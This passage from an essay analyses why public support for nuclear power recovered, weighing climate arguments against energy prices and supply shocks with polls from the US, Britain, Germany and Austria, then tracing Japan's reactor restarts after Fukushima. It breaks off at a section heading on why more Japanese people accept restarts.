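Activists' arguments may have had little effect on everyone else. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to give, in their own words, their main reason for favouring or opposing more nuclear plants. Forty percent of supporters said nuclear power is clean or low-carbon, twice the share who called it efficient, the next most common answer. Only 10 percent mentioned reliability. Among opponents, 44 percent mentioned safety.

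Fifty-nine percent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, and the supporters who gave cleanness or low carbon as a reason made up about a quarter of all adults. This is the best evidence that the climate argument persuaded the public. But "clean" can also mean that a plant makes no smoke, so some of these people may not have been thinking about the climate.

The reasons people give for an opinion may not be what caused it. *Does nuclear energy produce neodymium?*, a paper that reports several experiments, concludes that people's negative view of nuclear energy leads them to assume that it pollutes. Similarly, people who like reactors for other reasons may well call them clean when a pollster asks why.

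Giving respondents a list of reasons produces very different results from Pew's. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found that 74 percent agreed that nuclear plants generate electricity reliably, 72 percent that they help the economy while reducing pollution, and 72 percent that they keep America competitive and energy independent. Sixty-nine percent backed nuclear power because it does not emit pollutants that harm health or the climate. Because most respondents agreed with nearly every reason, the results give very little indication of which one matters.

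Kuhika Gupta and three colleagues at the University of Oklahoma have surveyed Americans every year since 2006 and described the results up to July 2022 in an article for Innovation News Network. They asked people to rate various risks and benefits of nuclear power, then tested which ratings best predicted support, rather than asking people for their reasons. The strongest predictor among the benefits was reliability, the belief that reactors produce a lot of electricity whatever the weather or time of day, followed by energy independence. Once the model included those benefits and the risks, ratings of the climate and environmental benefits had little or no effect. The risks that mattered most were an accident with a large release of radiation and an accident while moving or storing spent fuel.

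In every survey from 2006 to 2022, people who worried about climate change were less likely to support conventional reactors than those who did not. The researchers attribute this partly to the history of the environmental movement. Many environmentalists and Democrats inherited their opposition to nuclear power along with their concern for the environment.

Other studies agree that climate worry works differently for nuclear power. *Determining feature importance for actionable climate change mitigation policies* (2020) applied machine learning to a national survey of Americans to identify what best predicts support for different policies. Perceived climate risk was the strongest predictor of support for renewable energy but played only a limited part in support for nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a 2011 Swiss survey in which the belief that nuclear power secures the energy supply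 had five times as much influence on acceptance as the belief that it helps the climate.

These studies compare people with one another at a given time, so they are weak evidence of what made opinion change. Suppose the climate argument persuades someone to like nuclear power, and she then starts to rate reactors as reliable too. In a statistical model, her support would appear to come from reliability, even though the climate argument caused it. The Oklahoma result is strong evidence that people worried about climate change did not lead the recovery, but weaker evidence that the climate argument persuaded nobody.

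Ignorance may also have limited the argument's effect. In one survey that de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, more than half of the Americans polled thought nuclear energy was at least a moderate cause of climate change. These people probably had a vague impression that nuclear plants are dirty, and they had no climate reason to want reactors unless they learned that reactors don't burn anything.

### What happens when people hear the climate case

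Experiments can better show cause and effect because researchers choose who hears the argument. The results that de Kirby and Nordhaus collect are mostly disappointing for advocates. In a 2010 survey of several rich countries, a message about climate change raised American support for nuclear energy by 5 points, the smallest rise in any country surveyed. A psychological experiment in Britain found no effect. Telling people that renewables were more expensive than they thought raised support for nuclear power by 4 percent but cut support for renewables by nearly 25 percent.

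Britain has the longest record of research on the climate argument, because its government promoted reactors as a climate measure from the mid-2000s. In *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!*, Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008) surveyed 1,491 people in the autumn of 2005 and found what they called "reluctant acceptance". Respondents saw both climate change and nuclear power as risky. More would accept reactors if they helped limit climate change than would otherwise, but very few preferred them to renewables.

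In March 2013, Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues asked 961 people many of the same questions (*Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain*, 2013). The table gives the percentage who agreed in each year.

| Statement | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, I support nuclear power | 26 | 32 |
| I would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to tackle climate change | 54 | 47 |
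| Promoting renewable energy is a better way to tackle climate change | 78 | 61 |
| We should explore all other options before nuclear power | 74 | 53 |

The climate argument seems to have added little to support for new nuclear stations in 2013. Poortinga and colleagues found that 42 percent supported building new stations to replace old ones when the question did not mention the climate, while 47 percent of the same people would accept new stations for the climate's sake, a difference of 5 points. Energy security added 10 points, since 52 percent would accept new stations if they helped to secure the energy supply. Neither comparison is exact, because accepting something is easier than supporting it. The climate's effect looks larger, at 15 points, when compared with the 32 percent who supported nuclear power in general, but that question covered nuclear power as a whole and let people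 say that they were unsure.

Acceptance on climate grounds also depends on how worried people are about climate change. In Britain it was 56 percent in 2010 and fell 9 points by 2013, while the share of people concerned about climate change fell from 71 to 60 percent. Fukushima, which happened between the two surveys, may have contributed, but the researchers thought growing climate scepticism might explain as much of the fall. British opinion did not change dramatically after the accident, although Pidgeon and his colleagues had warned in 2008 that a major accident anywhere could have that effect. Reluctant acceptance proved fairly durable, at least in a country far from the accident.

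People's answers about nuclear power seem to depend more on how a question lets them express dislike than on whether it mentions climate. In *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security*, Corner, Venables and colleagues (2011) analysed the 2010 survey of 1,822 people. On ordinary questions, people who were more concerned about the climate were less likely to favour nuclear power. On questions that let people say they disliked it but would accept it under certain conditions, those more concerned about the climate were more likely to accept it. The researchers concluded that concern about the climate increases acceptance only when people think their preferred options have run out.

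In the most recent experiment, Biten Butorac and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in each of six European countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain) in April and May 2025. They showed each person three pairs of imaginary plans for nuclear plants and asked which plan in each pair they preferred. Half the people saw plans for advanced versions of today's reactors, and half saw plans for fusion, which joins atoms instead of splitting them. The researchers varied nine features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice. The price of electricity had the largest effect. Lower carbon dioxide emissions also made people more likely to choose a plan, but by much less.

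That is a good test of how much people care about their bills, but a poor test of the climate argument. The plans' emissions ranged from 7.5 to 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 820 for a coal plant. Because every plan had such low emissions, even a committed environmentalist had little reason to choose between them on that basis. A fairer experiment would have included a coal plant. *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* makes a similar point, that many liberals there favour nuclear power because they compare it with coal.

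Presenting nuclear power as a climate solution does not seem to reduce conservative support for it. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe an experiment by Feldman and Hart, who showed Republicans several low-carbon policies and presented each as a solution to pollution, energy dependence or climate change. Mentioning the climate reduced Republican support for every policy except nuclear expansion.

### Permission to change

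Even if the climate argument changed few minds among the public, it may have influenced a smaller group. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that nearly all politicians, activists and journalists know that reactors emit no carbon dioxide, while much of the public doesn't. The argument may have given leading Democrats and environmentalists a respectable reason to drop their opposition. If ordinary people take their cue from leaders on their own side, some of their followers may then have done the same without weighing the argument themselves.

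Polling offers some support for this. *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns* (Bisconti, 2021) describes an "Obama bump" in 2010 and a "Biden bump" in 2021. Bisconti reports that support rose in both years mainly because more Democrats favored nuclear energy, which she attributes to endorsements by Democratic leaders. By May 2021, Biden and Trump voters supported nuclear energy about equally.

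But the timing doesn't fully fit, because in Gallup's series Democratic support peaked in 2009, a year before the Obama bump. Bisconti also lists climate change and recent energy supply problems among the causes of the 2021 rise, and nobody has separated their effects from Biden's. The largest difficulty is that Republican support has risen about as much as Democratic support since 2020, which permission from Democratic leaders can't explain. The Republican increase probably owes more to energy shortages and to Republican politicians.

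Steady worry about the climate fits the permission theory reasonably well. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) reports that more Americans thought nuclear power a good way to generate electricity in 2024 than in 2013, although their views on climate change had barely moved. If growing fear of warming had driven the recovery, concern about the climate should have risen too. Environmentalists may have been as worried as before but drawn a different conclusion. The figures are equally consistent with climate concerns having played no part in the recovery.

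The permission theory is more plausible for parties and campaign groups than for voters. The Finnish Greens had twice left governments over reactors, so their 2022 vote to accept nuclear power removed an obstacle, whatever Finnish voters thought about carbon. A party can also stop resisting nuclear power even if its members accept it only reluctantly.

Small reactors may have made it easier for environmentalists to change sides. In the 2022 Oklahoma survey, excluding people who were unsure, 65 percent of those most worried about climate change supported small modular reactors, while less than half supported conventional ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the new designs could let environmentalists leave the movement's anti-nuclear past behind. An activist who spent thirty years opposing large reactors can support a small one without saying she was wrong about the large ones.

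## Energy prices and supply shocks

A second explanation for nuclear power's recovery is that people accept reactors when energy is expensive or scarce. Someone who is struggling with a heating bill, or who fears that a hostile country will cut off the gas, has more to gain from a reactor than someone with cheap and plentiful power. She may accept one even if she still thinks it is just as dangerous. If this is what happened, the stigma may not have weakened much, and support should fall again when energy gets cheap.

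### Fifty years of American polls

The political scientist Eric Smith compared American polls from 1977 to 1988 with the state of the economy. According to de Kirby and Nordhaus, he found that support for offshore oil drilling rose with inflation and petrol prices, but that median income and GDP had no similar effect. Support for building nuclear plants followed the same pattern once he controlled for the Three Mile Island accident. In their Oklahoma surveys, Kuhika Gupta and her colleagues found that reliability was the benefit that best predicted support for nuclear power. They later analysed nearly 50 years of polls and concluded that risks to the energy supply explained about as much of the variation in support as the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima combined.

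Gallup has also noticed that, since 1994, Americans have generally been more favourable to nuclear energy when oil was expensive. Oil prices collapsed in the second half of 2014, and in March 2016 Gallup found the only majority against nuclear energy in its series.

In the late 1970s, the price of oil was directly relevant to nuclear power, because oil-fired plants made about a sixth of American electricity and reactors could replace them. Oil now makes less than 1 percent, but its price may still affect what people think of nuclear power. Petrol is the one kind of energy whose price people see on a large sign every few days, and an expensive tank of it may put them in favour of producing more energy of any kind. Natural gas, which makes a lot of electricity, also tends to be expensive when oil is.

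In a 2016 poll by the University of Texas at Austin, 80 percent of people who supported nuclear power gave its steady, reliable supply as their top reason, and 20 percent gave its lack of emissions. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, far more supporters said it was clean than said it was reliable. Supporters' reasons may have changed, but the difference may also come from how the pollsters asked.

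### Years that do not fit

In 1994, when oil cost less than $20 a barrel, 57 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy. In March 2001 only 46 percent did, although oil was considerably more expensive and California's grid operator had recently ordered rolling blackouts. Support also fell in 1979 and 1980 while oil prices soared. The accident at Three Mile Island can explain much of that decline, but no such accident occurred between 1994 and 2001.

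The years since 2022 fit even less well with the idea that worry about energy drives support for nuclear power. In March 2022, when petrol prices were soaring, 47 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about the availability and affordability of energy, close to the highest level Gallup had recorded. Support for nuclear energy was 51 percent, just 2 points higher than in 2019. By March 2025, the share who worried a great deal had fallen to 35 percent, but support for nuclear energy had risen to 61 percent.

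Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have contributed to the rise in support. Opinion might also lag prices by a year or two, as it seems to have done after 2014, but if the delay can be any length, the explanation fits almost any set of polls. A better argument for the price explanation is that petrol was the wrong price to look at, because American electricity bills kept rising after petrol got cheaper. However, Gallup asked about energy in general, so people worried about their electricity bills could have said so.

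If scarcity makes people want more energy, they should want more of other fuels as well as nuclear power. As a check, the table gives the percentage of Gallup respondents who wanted the country to put more emphasis on each energy source.

| Source | 2013 | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 37 | 32 | 39 | 46 |
| Natural gas | 65 | 46 | 49 | 42 |
| Oil | 46 | 28 | 38 | 34 |
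| Coal | 31 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Between 2019 and 2021, support for both nuclear power and oil rose, as the scarcity explanation predicts. The 2021 poll began about two weeks after a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, which may have contributed. Between 2021 and 2026, though, support for nuclear power rose another 7 points while support for oil and gas fell. Roughly half of nuclear power's rise since 2019 had happened by March 2021, about a year before Russia invaded Ukraine. The exact share is uncertain because the 2019 figures come from half the usual sample.

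The Pew Research Center found a different pattern when it asked what the federal government should encourage. Between 2022 and March 2026, support rose by 7 points for coal mining, 5 for oil and gas drilling, and a small amount for nuclear power. Among Republicans, the increases were 13, 11 and 12 points, but support for encouraging wind and solar power fell by 10 points. Republicans were probably following their party, which had come to favour fossil fuels and nuclear power over renewables. Energy scarcity could explain the increases, but it would have given them little reason to turn against wind and solar.

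### Europe in 2021 and 2022

The evidence from Europe is much stronger. Brugidou and Bouillet compared surveys from 2021 and 2022 in six western European countries. Support for nuclear power rose by 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. It rose less in France, where it was already high. In Germany and Italy, both long hostile to nuclear power, the share of people strongly opposed also shrank.

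Support for nuclear power rose on average by 28 percent from its 2021 level, while support for gas-fired plants rose by 18 percent and for coal-fired plants by 39 percent. Support for renewables stayed level or fell. Coal emits more carbon dioxide than any other major source of electricity, so people who came to support nuclear power because of global warming should have wanted less coal power. Coal and nuclear plants can both run in any weather, and neither needs Russian gas.

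The fact that support for coal rose is more informative than the size of the rise. Coal was probably unpopular to begin with, so even a small gain would be a large percentage increase. A rise from 18 to 25 percent, for example, would be a 39 percent increase but a gain of only 7 points. Renewables also had less room to grow, since in many cases their support was still above 70 percent in 2022. Even so, it is hard to see how worry about the climate could have made coal more popular at all.

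When the same surveys asked people to name the most important issues, concern about the environment held up through 2022, but concern about the cost of living rose sharply and became dominant. Fear of risk declined as the Covid-19 pandemic eased. Brugidou and Bouillet argue that the public tends to view nuclear power critically when preoccupied with risk, and often more favorably when preoccupied with money.

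Cues from party leaders also don't explain this rise well. Support went up on both the left and the right, and people with no party, about a third of the sample, moved from relative opposition to a roughly even split.

Brugidou and Bouillet explain the change using political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and that politicians and the public learn about at the same time. Because everyone is paying attention to the same problem, governments can for a while adopt policies that were out of reach before. Chernobyl and Fukushima were focusing events that hurt nuclear power. The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was one that helped it, because it showed Europeans how much they depended on Russian gas.

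It is less clear how much of the effect came from the war itself. European gas prices were already climbing steeply in autumn 2021, months before the invasion, and both the price rise and the invasion happened between the two surveys. Either would make energy seem scarce, so the distinction matters little for the scarcity explanation. It matters more for predicting what happens next, because prices can fall back within a year while distrust of Russia could last for decades.

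### The French survey with opposing narratives

Researchers surveyed people in France in October 2020, June 2021 and June 2022 to try to separate the effect of events on opinion from the effect of arguments. Each time, they asked about the future of nuclear power, presented two detailed and opposing narratives, and then asked the same question again. One narrative described the benefits of running France entirely on renewable energy, and the other described the benefits of combining renewables with nuclear power.

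In 2020, about a third of people ended up in favor, a third undecided and a third against. The narratives moved opinion in both directions, and the changes cancelled out.

In 2021, the answers to the opening question had barely changed, but more people moved towards nuclear power after reading the narratives. The share choosing the all-renewable future was 9 points lower than in 2020, while the share choosing the mix with nuclear power was only 3 points higher. Brugidou and Bouillet connect this with that year's regional elections, in which right and far-right parties campaigned against wind farms. Voters' support for wind power seems to have fallen more than their support for nuclear power rose.

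In June 2022, 53 percent of respondents favoured nuclear power before reading anything, 15 points more than a year earlier. Reading narratives that made the case for nuclear power added another 5 points. Events during the year therefore accounted for most of the change.

Brugidou and Bouillet both work at EDF, which hopes to build more reactors in France. This is a reason for caution about the 5 points, because a poorly written argument for renewables would favour nuclear power. The 15 points are harder to dismiss, since people gave those answers first. But the survey can't separate the effect of gas prices from the effects of other events in France that year. President Macron announced a programme of new reactors two weeks before the invasion, and energy was a prominent issue in the spring's presidential election.

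### Support was already rising

Brugidou and Bouillet also report that several regular surveys had shown a gradual rise in support since 2019. In the United States, support for building more plants rose by 7 points between 2020 and 2021 in Pew Research Center polls. In Germany, 50.1 percent supported nuclear power and 42.8 percent opposed it in a May 2021 Civey poll, according to slides from Nuklearia (2021), a group that campaigns for nuclear power. The group has a reason to publicise a favourable poll, but the result is at least in line with the others.

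So the war didn't start the recovery, but it probably sped it up in Europe, where support rose 12 to 18 points in about a year. American support for more plants took two years, from 2021 to 2023, to rise another 7 points. This difference fits the scarcity explanation, since the United States produces more gas than it uses, whereas several European governments were making plans in 2022 to ration it.

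### After prices fell

European gas prices peaked in August 2022 and had fallen by more than three-quarters by the following spring. If scarcity alone had sustained support for nuclear power, that support should have fallen too. Germany is a good place to check this because pollsters there have kept asking about nuclear power.

In April 2022, 53 percent of Germans said the remaining nuclear plants should stay open for the time being, according to *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (Staudenmaier, 2022). In the same poll, 87 percent supported expanding renewables faster, and 58 percent wanted to buy more oil and gas from Qatar or Saudi Arabia. Most even backed a temporary speed limit on the Autobahn, long a taboo in German politics. People seem to have been willing to accept almost anything that would replace Russian energy, including keeping the reactors open.

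Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Two years later, in a poll of 1,007 people, 55 percent wanted the country to return to nuclear power, 36 percent were against it and 9 percent were undecided (Shelton, *German poll*, 2025; Statista, *Befürworten Sie den Wiedereinstieg von Deutschland in die Atomkraft?*, 2025). In an online survey of 1,944 people by SINUS-Institut and YouGov in March 2026, 53 percent said the nuclear exit had been wrong and 40 percent said it had been right (SINUS-Institut, *40 Jahre Tschernobyl*, 2026).

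| Date | Question put to Germans | Pro-nuclear answer | Anti-nuclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Support nuclear power? | 50% | 43% |
| April 2022 | Keep the remaining plants open for now? | 53% | – |
| March 2025 | Return to nuclear power? | 55% | 36% |
| March 2026 | Was the exit right or wrong? | 53% | 40% |

The four results come from different questions, so the small differences between them mean nothing. They do show that opinion did not swing back against nuclear power once gas got cheaper. However, the first row has half of Germans already supporting nuclear power in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Brugidou and Bouillet's 15-point rise. The surveys used different samples and wording, so their levels are probably not comparable.

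Young people's answers show how unreliable such comparisons can be. In the 2021 poll, Germans aged 18 to 29 were the most favourable age group, at 58 percent, and Nuklearia highlighted this in its slides. In the 2026 poll, that age group was the least likely to call the exit wrong, at 38 percent, compared with 60 percent of people aged 70 or over.

The 2026 poll also asked which sources of electricity Germany should use in future, and people could choose as many as they liked. Only 39 percent chose nuclear power, behind solar (62 percent), wind (60) and hydropower (50). So at least 14 percent of Germans regret the exit but don't want nuclear power in future. They may think it was wasteful to close working reactors and would also be wasteful to build new ones. Only 9 percent chose coal, so its greater appeal in 2022 had mostly faded, or people had never wanted to use it long term.

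Security of supply was still the most persuasive argument for nuclear power. Fifty-two percent of Germans favoured it for a secure supply, 50 percent for cheaper electricity and 44 percent for the climate. British respondents had also ranked security above climate in 2013. Seventy-one percent of Germans worried little or not at all about a serious nuclear accident in Europe, although 59 percent believed that the war in Ukraine had made one more likely. More Germans feared the unsolved problem of nuclear waste (54 percent) than an accident.

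Austria shows the limits of the scarcity explanation. Before the war it got most of its gas from Russia, a larger share than Germany did. Yet in a parallel survey in March 2026 only 12 percent of Austrians wanted nuclear power in the electricity mix, and 76 percent thought their country was right to do without it. Arguments about security, cost and climate each persuaded about half as many people as in Germany. Austria built a reactor in the 1970s but voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and rejecting nuclear power has since become close to a national consensus. A supply shock seems to change opinion much less where hardly anyone was undecided beforehand.

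### The oil crisis of 2026

In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed, closed, and oil reached its highest price since 2023. If expensive energy reliably raised support for nuclear power, polls should have begun to show an increase.

Americans did not become noticeably more worried about energy in the first weeks of the war. FOX6's *Poll* (2026) reports that 35 percent of the people Gallup interviewed from 2 to 18 March worried a great deal about it, the same as a year before. Support for putting more emphasis on nuclear power reached a record high in that poll, but Gallup had last asked the question in 2021, so the poll cannot show how much of the increase came before the war.

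Germans noticed the higher prices quickly. The polling institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen asks them each month to name the country's biggest problems. In its *Politbarometer April 2026* (2026), the share who named costs, prices and wages had risen from 16 to 25 percent in three weeks, making this the most-named problem for the first time in nearly four years. Eighty-one percent thought the government was doing too little about rising energy prices. The share who named climate and energy supply stayed at 16 percent, so Germans seem to have experienced the crisis more as a problem of cost than of shortage.

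There is no sign that this made them keener on reactors. In mid-March, when the war was already under way, 53 percent called the exit wrong, about the same as in the 2025 poll. In an April poll by Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, 57 percent said Germany was expanding renewables too slowly and 15 percent said too fast. In another German poll in October, 88 percent wanted more independence in energy imports, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026). People who want that could favor solar panels as easily as reactors, which would need imported uranium.

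Switzerland may be an exception. SRF's *Atomkraft* describes a survey by the research institute gfs.bern that found growing acceptance of new nuclear plants, with a secure supply as the main motive. The institute interviewed people in late March and early April 2026 and compared the results with those of a year earlier, so some of the increase may have come before the war. It also did the survey for the association of Swiss electricity companies.

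The crisis of 2026 is an imperfect test. Most of these polls come from its first six weeks, and the European shift of 2022 may have taken longer to develop. The shortages also differed. In 2022 Europe was short of gas, which it burns to make electricity, so nuclear power was an obvious substitute. In 2026 people noticed petrol prices first, and nuclear power can't replace petrol unless they drive electric cars.

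### Opinion without reactors

German politicians came to share the public's regret. In a motion before the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, the far-right party AfD listed leaders of other parties who had expressed it. In January Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a big mistake, and in March his economy minister, Katherina Reiche, called it a huge one. On 15 April Jens Spahn, who leads the conservative CDU/CSU in parliament, suggested restarting closed reactors.

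A week later a parliamentary committee considered an AfD proposal to restart five of them, with a combined capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Bundestag records show that Spahn's own CDU/CSU group rejected the idea, saying that dismantling was so far advanced that a restart was pure fantasy. They also show that in May the group told the committee a short-term return was impossible and criticised the AfD for playing down the risks of nuclear power.

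Even without the dismantling, the majority in the polls would have been hard to turn into policy. AfD voters are the most united, with 90 percent calling the exit wrong, but the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD. The conservatives govern with the Social Democrats, but 63 percent of conservative voters think the exit was wrong, while 62 percent of Social Democratic voters think it was right.

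## Japan: restarting reactors after Fukushima

By the time most Germans regretted their nuclear exit, crews were already dismantling the reactors. Japan also shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, but most stayed intact, so their owners could ask to restart them. No country is a harder test of whether a nuclear stigma can weaken, because the accident happened in Japan and emptied towns there, and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the wrecked plant, wants to run reactors again.

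Japan had 54 reactors before March 2011. By May 2012 none was running, for the first time in 42 years, according to the timeline in *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Two reactors at Ōi ran for about a year from July 2012, and then the country had almost two years without nuclear power. In August 2015, a reactor at Sendai became the first to restart under new safety rules. Owners have retired 21 of the 54, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi. Of the 33 that remain, 15 had restarted by January 2026.

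### What a restart requires

Before the accident, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed the agency that supervised its safety. The government replaced that agency in September 2012 with an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which introduced tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorist attacks in July 2013. Each owner has to convince the Authority that its plant meets these standards. Approval depends heavily on the owner's estimate of the strongest ground shaking the plant must withstand, which the Authority checks. A review can take ten years, and it can fail if the owner's figures turn out to be false, as happened at the Hamaoka plant in 2026.

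The owner also has to build whatever the standards require. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, this includes a seawall 15 metres above sea level, devices to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Owners must also build an antiterrorism facility with a separate emergency control room, from which staff could keep the reactor cool if, say, an aircraft hit the main building. A reactor can run without this facility only until a deadline. Japan Today's *Anti-terrorism steps at Niigata nuclear reactor delayed to 2029* reports that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's superintendent, Takeyuki Inagaki, described the job as several times the size of constructing a reactor building and complained that he couldn't find enough workers.

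The host town and the governor of the prefecture must then consent to a restart. Their veto rests on custom and on agreements between utilities and local governments rather than on law, but utilities respect it, so a single election can delay a restart. In October 2016, voters in Niigata prefecture, home to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, elected a governor who had pledged to refuse consent, by 528,455 votes to 465,044, according to the German broadcaster DW.

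Local governments also need plans for evacuating everyone within 30 kilometres. The Authority doesn't judge these plans, so arguments about roads, buses and shelters usually become part of the dispute about consent. Courts can intervene at any stage. In 2016 one ordered a newly restarted reactor at Takahama to shut down, and in 2021 another barred the Tokai No. 2 reactor from running because the evacuation plans were inadequate.

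### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. TEPCO badly wants it running again, because the company burns a lot of expensive fuel in other plants while paying to clean up Fukushima and compensate the victims.

The Authority cleared Units 6 and 7 in 2017. In 2021, after a series of security failures that included an unauthorised entry to the control room, it effectively banned the plant from restarting. It lifted the ban in 2023. TEPCO loaded fuel into Unit 7 in 2024, but it was going to miss that unit's October 2025 deadline for the antiterrorism facility, so it turned to Unit 6.

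Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart in November 2025. In return, he asked the government and TEPCO for seven things, including better evacuation planning, new roads and independent monitoring of TEPCO's performance, World Energy reports. In December the prefectural assembly backed him while about 300 people protested outside.

TEPCO planned to start the reactor on 20 January 2026, but on 17 January a setting error kept a control-rod alarm from sounding. The company checked the system and started the reactor on 21 January instead. A few hours later a different alarm went off as operators withdrew the control rods, and on 23 January TEPCO shut the reactor down. The fault was in a function that monitors the inverter, which regulates the motor that moves the rods. TEPCO decided the function was not needed for safety and changed its settings, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO to Restart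 Glitch-Hit Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor on Monday* (2026).

The reactor restarted on 9 February and began sending power to the grid a week later. On 12 March an alarm signalled a possible electrical leak. There was no leak, but a part connecting the generator to its earthing device had broken, and generation stopped until 22 March. Commercial operation began on 16 April, nearly two months later than planned (Kyodo News, *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*).

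Inagaki, who was a manager at Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, told CNA that the faults were not serious enough to affect nuclear safety (*Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*). He said he stopped the reactor in January because his staff were uneasy about continuing. A cautious operator should do that. But a country that idles its reactors for 14 years loses some of its ability to run them. Half of the people working at Unit 6 had never worked at a running plant, so TEPCO had to send them to other companies' reactors to learn what normal operation sounds and smells like.

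Restarting reactors is also expensive. CNA puts the safety upgrades at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa at nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about 7.4 billion dollars), and the anti-nuclear group CNIC objects that TEPCO is passing the cost on to its customers. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) expects Unit 6 to produce 9,500 gigawatt-hours a year. Recovering the cost of the upgrades from that unit's output alone over 20 years would add about 6 yen (4 US cents) to each kilowatt-hour, before interest.

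Unit 7 was supposed to run alongside Unit 6, but in November 2026 TEPCO said that Unit 7's antiterrorism facility would not be ready by August 2029 because the contractor needed at least another year. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*, Unit 6 must stop if its own facility isn't finished by April 2031, and in February 2025 TEPCO expected to finish it in September 2031. Unless the company has found a way to speed up, Unit 6 will shut down five years after a restart that took 14 years.

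### The national plan and the national pace

In its energy plans from 2014 on, the government promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In February 2025 the cabinet dropped that promise and committed to making maximum use of existing reactors, partly because it expected new data centres to need more electricity. It wants nuclear power to supply 20 percent of electricity in fiscal 2040. The current share is under 10 percent, and reaching the target would require running most of the 33 operable reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

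The new plan changes the wording of the policy more than the target. The 2018 plan still called for reducing dependence on nuclear power, and set a target of 20 to 22 percent of electricity by 2030. The new plan sets a target of about the same share by 2040.

A 2012 law limited Japan's reactors to 40 years of operation, with extensions to 60 in some cases. In 2023 parliament allowed some to run for longer than 60 years. In July 2026 the government announced it would also replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

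Restarts have not kept up with these ambitions. Japan's operable reactors ran at 33.6 percent of capacity in fiscal 2025, the highest rate since the accident but only 1.3 points above the year before. The peak, in fiscal 1998, was 84.2 percent. Kyodo News' *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity* reports that no other reactor was due to restart in fiscal 2026, because none had both passed the safety review and obtained local consent. Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, the next in line, had been due to restart in early 2027, but a seawall is taking longer than planned.

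### When opinion turned

In June 2011, three months after the accident, 74 percent of voters in a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun wanted Japan to phase out nuclear power, and 14 percent did not. The newspaper has asked every year since 2013 about restarting the idle reactors. Until 2021, about 30 percent were in favour and 50 to 60 percent were against.

The table shows the percentage results of polls by the Asahi, the business newspaper Nikkei and the news agency Jiji. The figures come from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, The Japan Times (2022), Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), DW and the Asahi.

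| Date | Pollster | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Asahi | 29 | 57 |
| September 2021 | Nikkei | 44 | – |
| Early 2022 | Asahi | 38 | 47 |
| March 2022 | Nikkei | 53 | 38 |
| July 2022 | Jiji | 48 | 28 |
| February 2023 | Asahi | 51 | 42 |
| February 2024 | Asahi | 50 | 35 |
| December 2025 | Jiji | 45 | 26 |
| February 2026 | Asahi | 51 | 35 |

Supporters of restarting reactors overtook opponents in 2022, or possibly a few months earlier. Nikkei's polls first found a majority for restarts in March 2022, but Nikkei asked whether reactors should restart "if safety can be ensured", and a person who doubts that they are safe could agree with that. The Asahi asked a plainer question and found more opponents than supporters in early 2022, but more supporters a year later.

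Support has not grown since then. In the Asahi's polls it was 51 percent in both 2023 and 2026. Opposition fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2024, and the share who took neither side rose by about as much. Nagata (2026), in *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, describes the same shift in a survey by an organisation that promotes understanding of nuclear energy. Its interviewers visited 1,200 people at home in autumn 2024. About a third said they didn't know what Japan should do with nuclear power, the highest share since the series began in 2006. People under 25 were especially unsure.

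Uncertainty among respondents explains some of the disagreement between pollsters. Jiji found 45 percent in favour of restarts in December 2025, and the Asahi found 51 percent two months later. In Jiji's poll, 29 percent had no opinion, compared with 14 percent in the Asahi's. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 63 percent in Jiji's poll and 59 percent in the Asahi's. The polls may differ mostly because one pollster pressed people harder to choose.

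Ten of Japan's 15 reactor restarts happened before public opinion turned in their favor. Owners restarted nine reactors between 2015 and 2018, when most Japanese people opposed restarts, and one in 2021. Five more have restarted since mid-2023. Restarts went ahead despite majority opposition and have not become much faster as public support has grown, because the regulator, governors and judges make the decisions.

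### Why more people accept restarts

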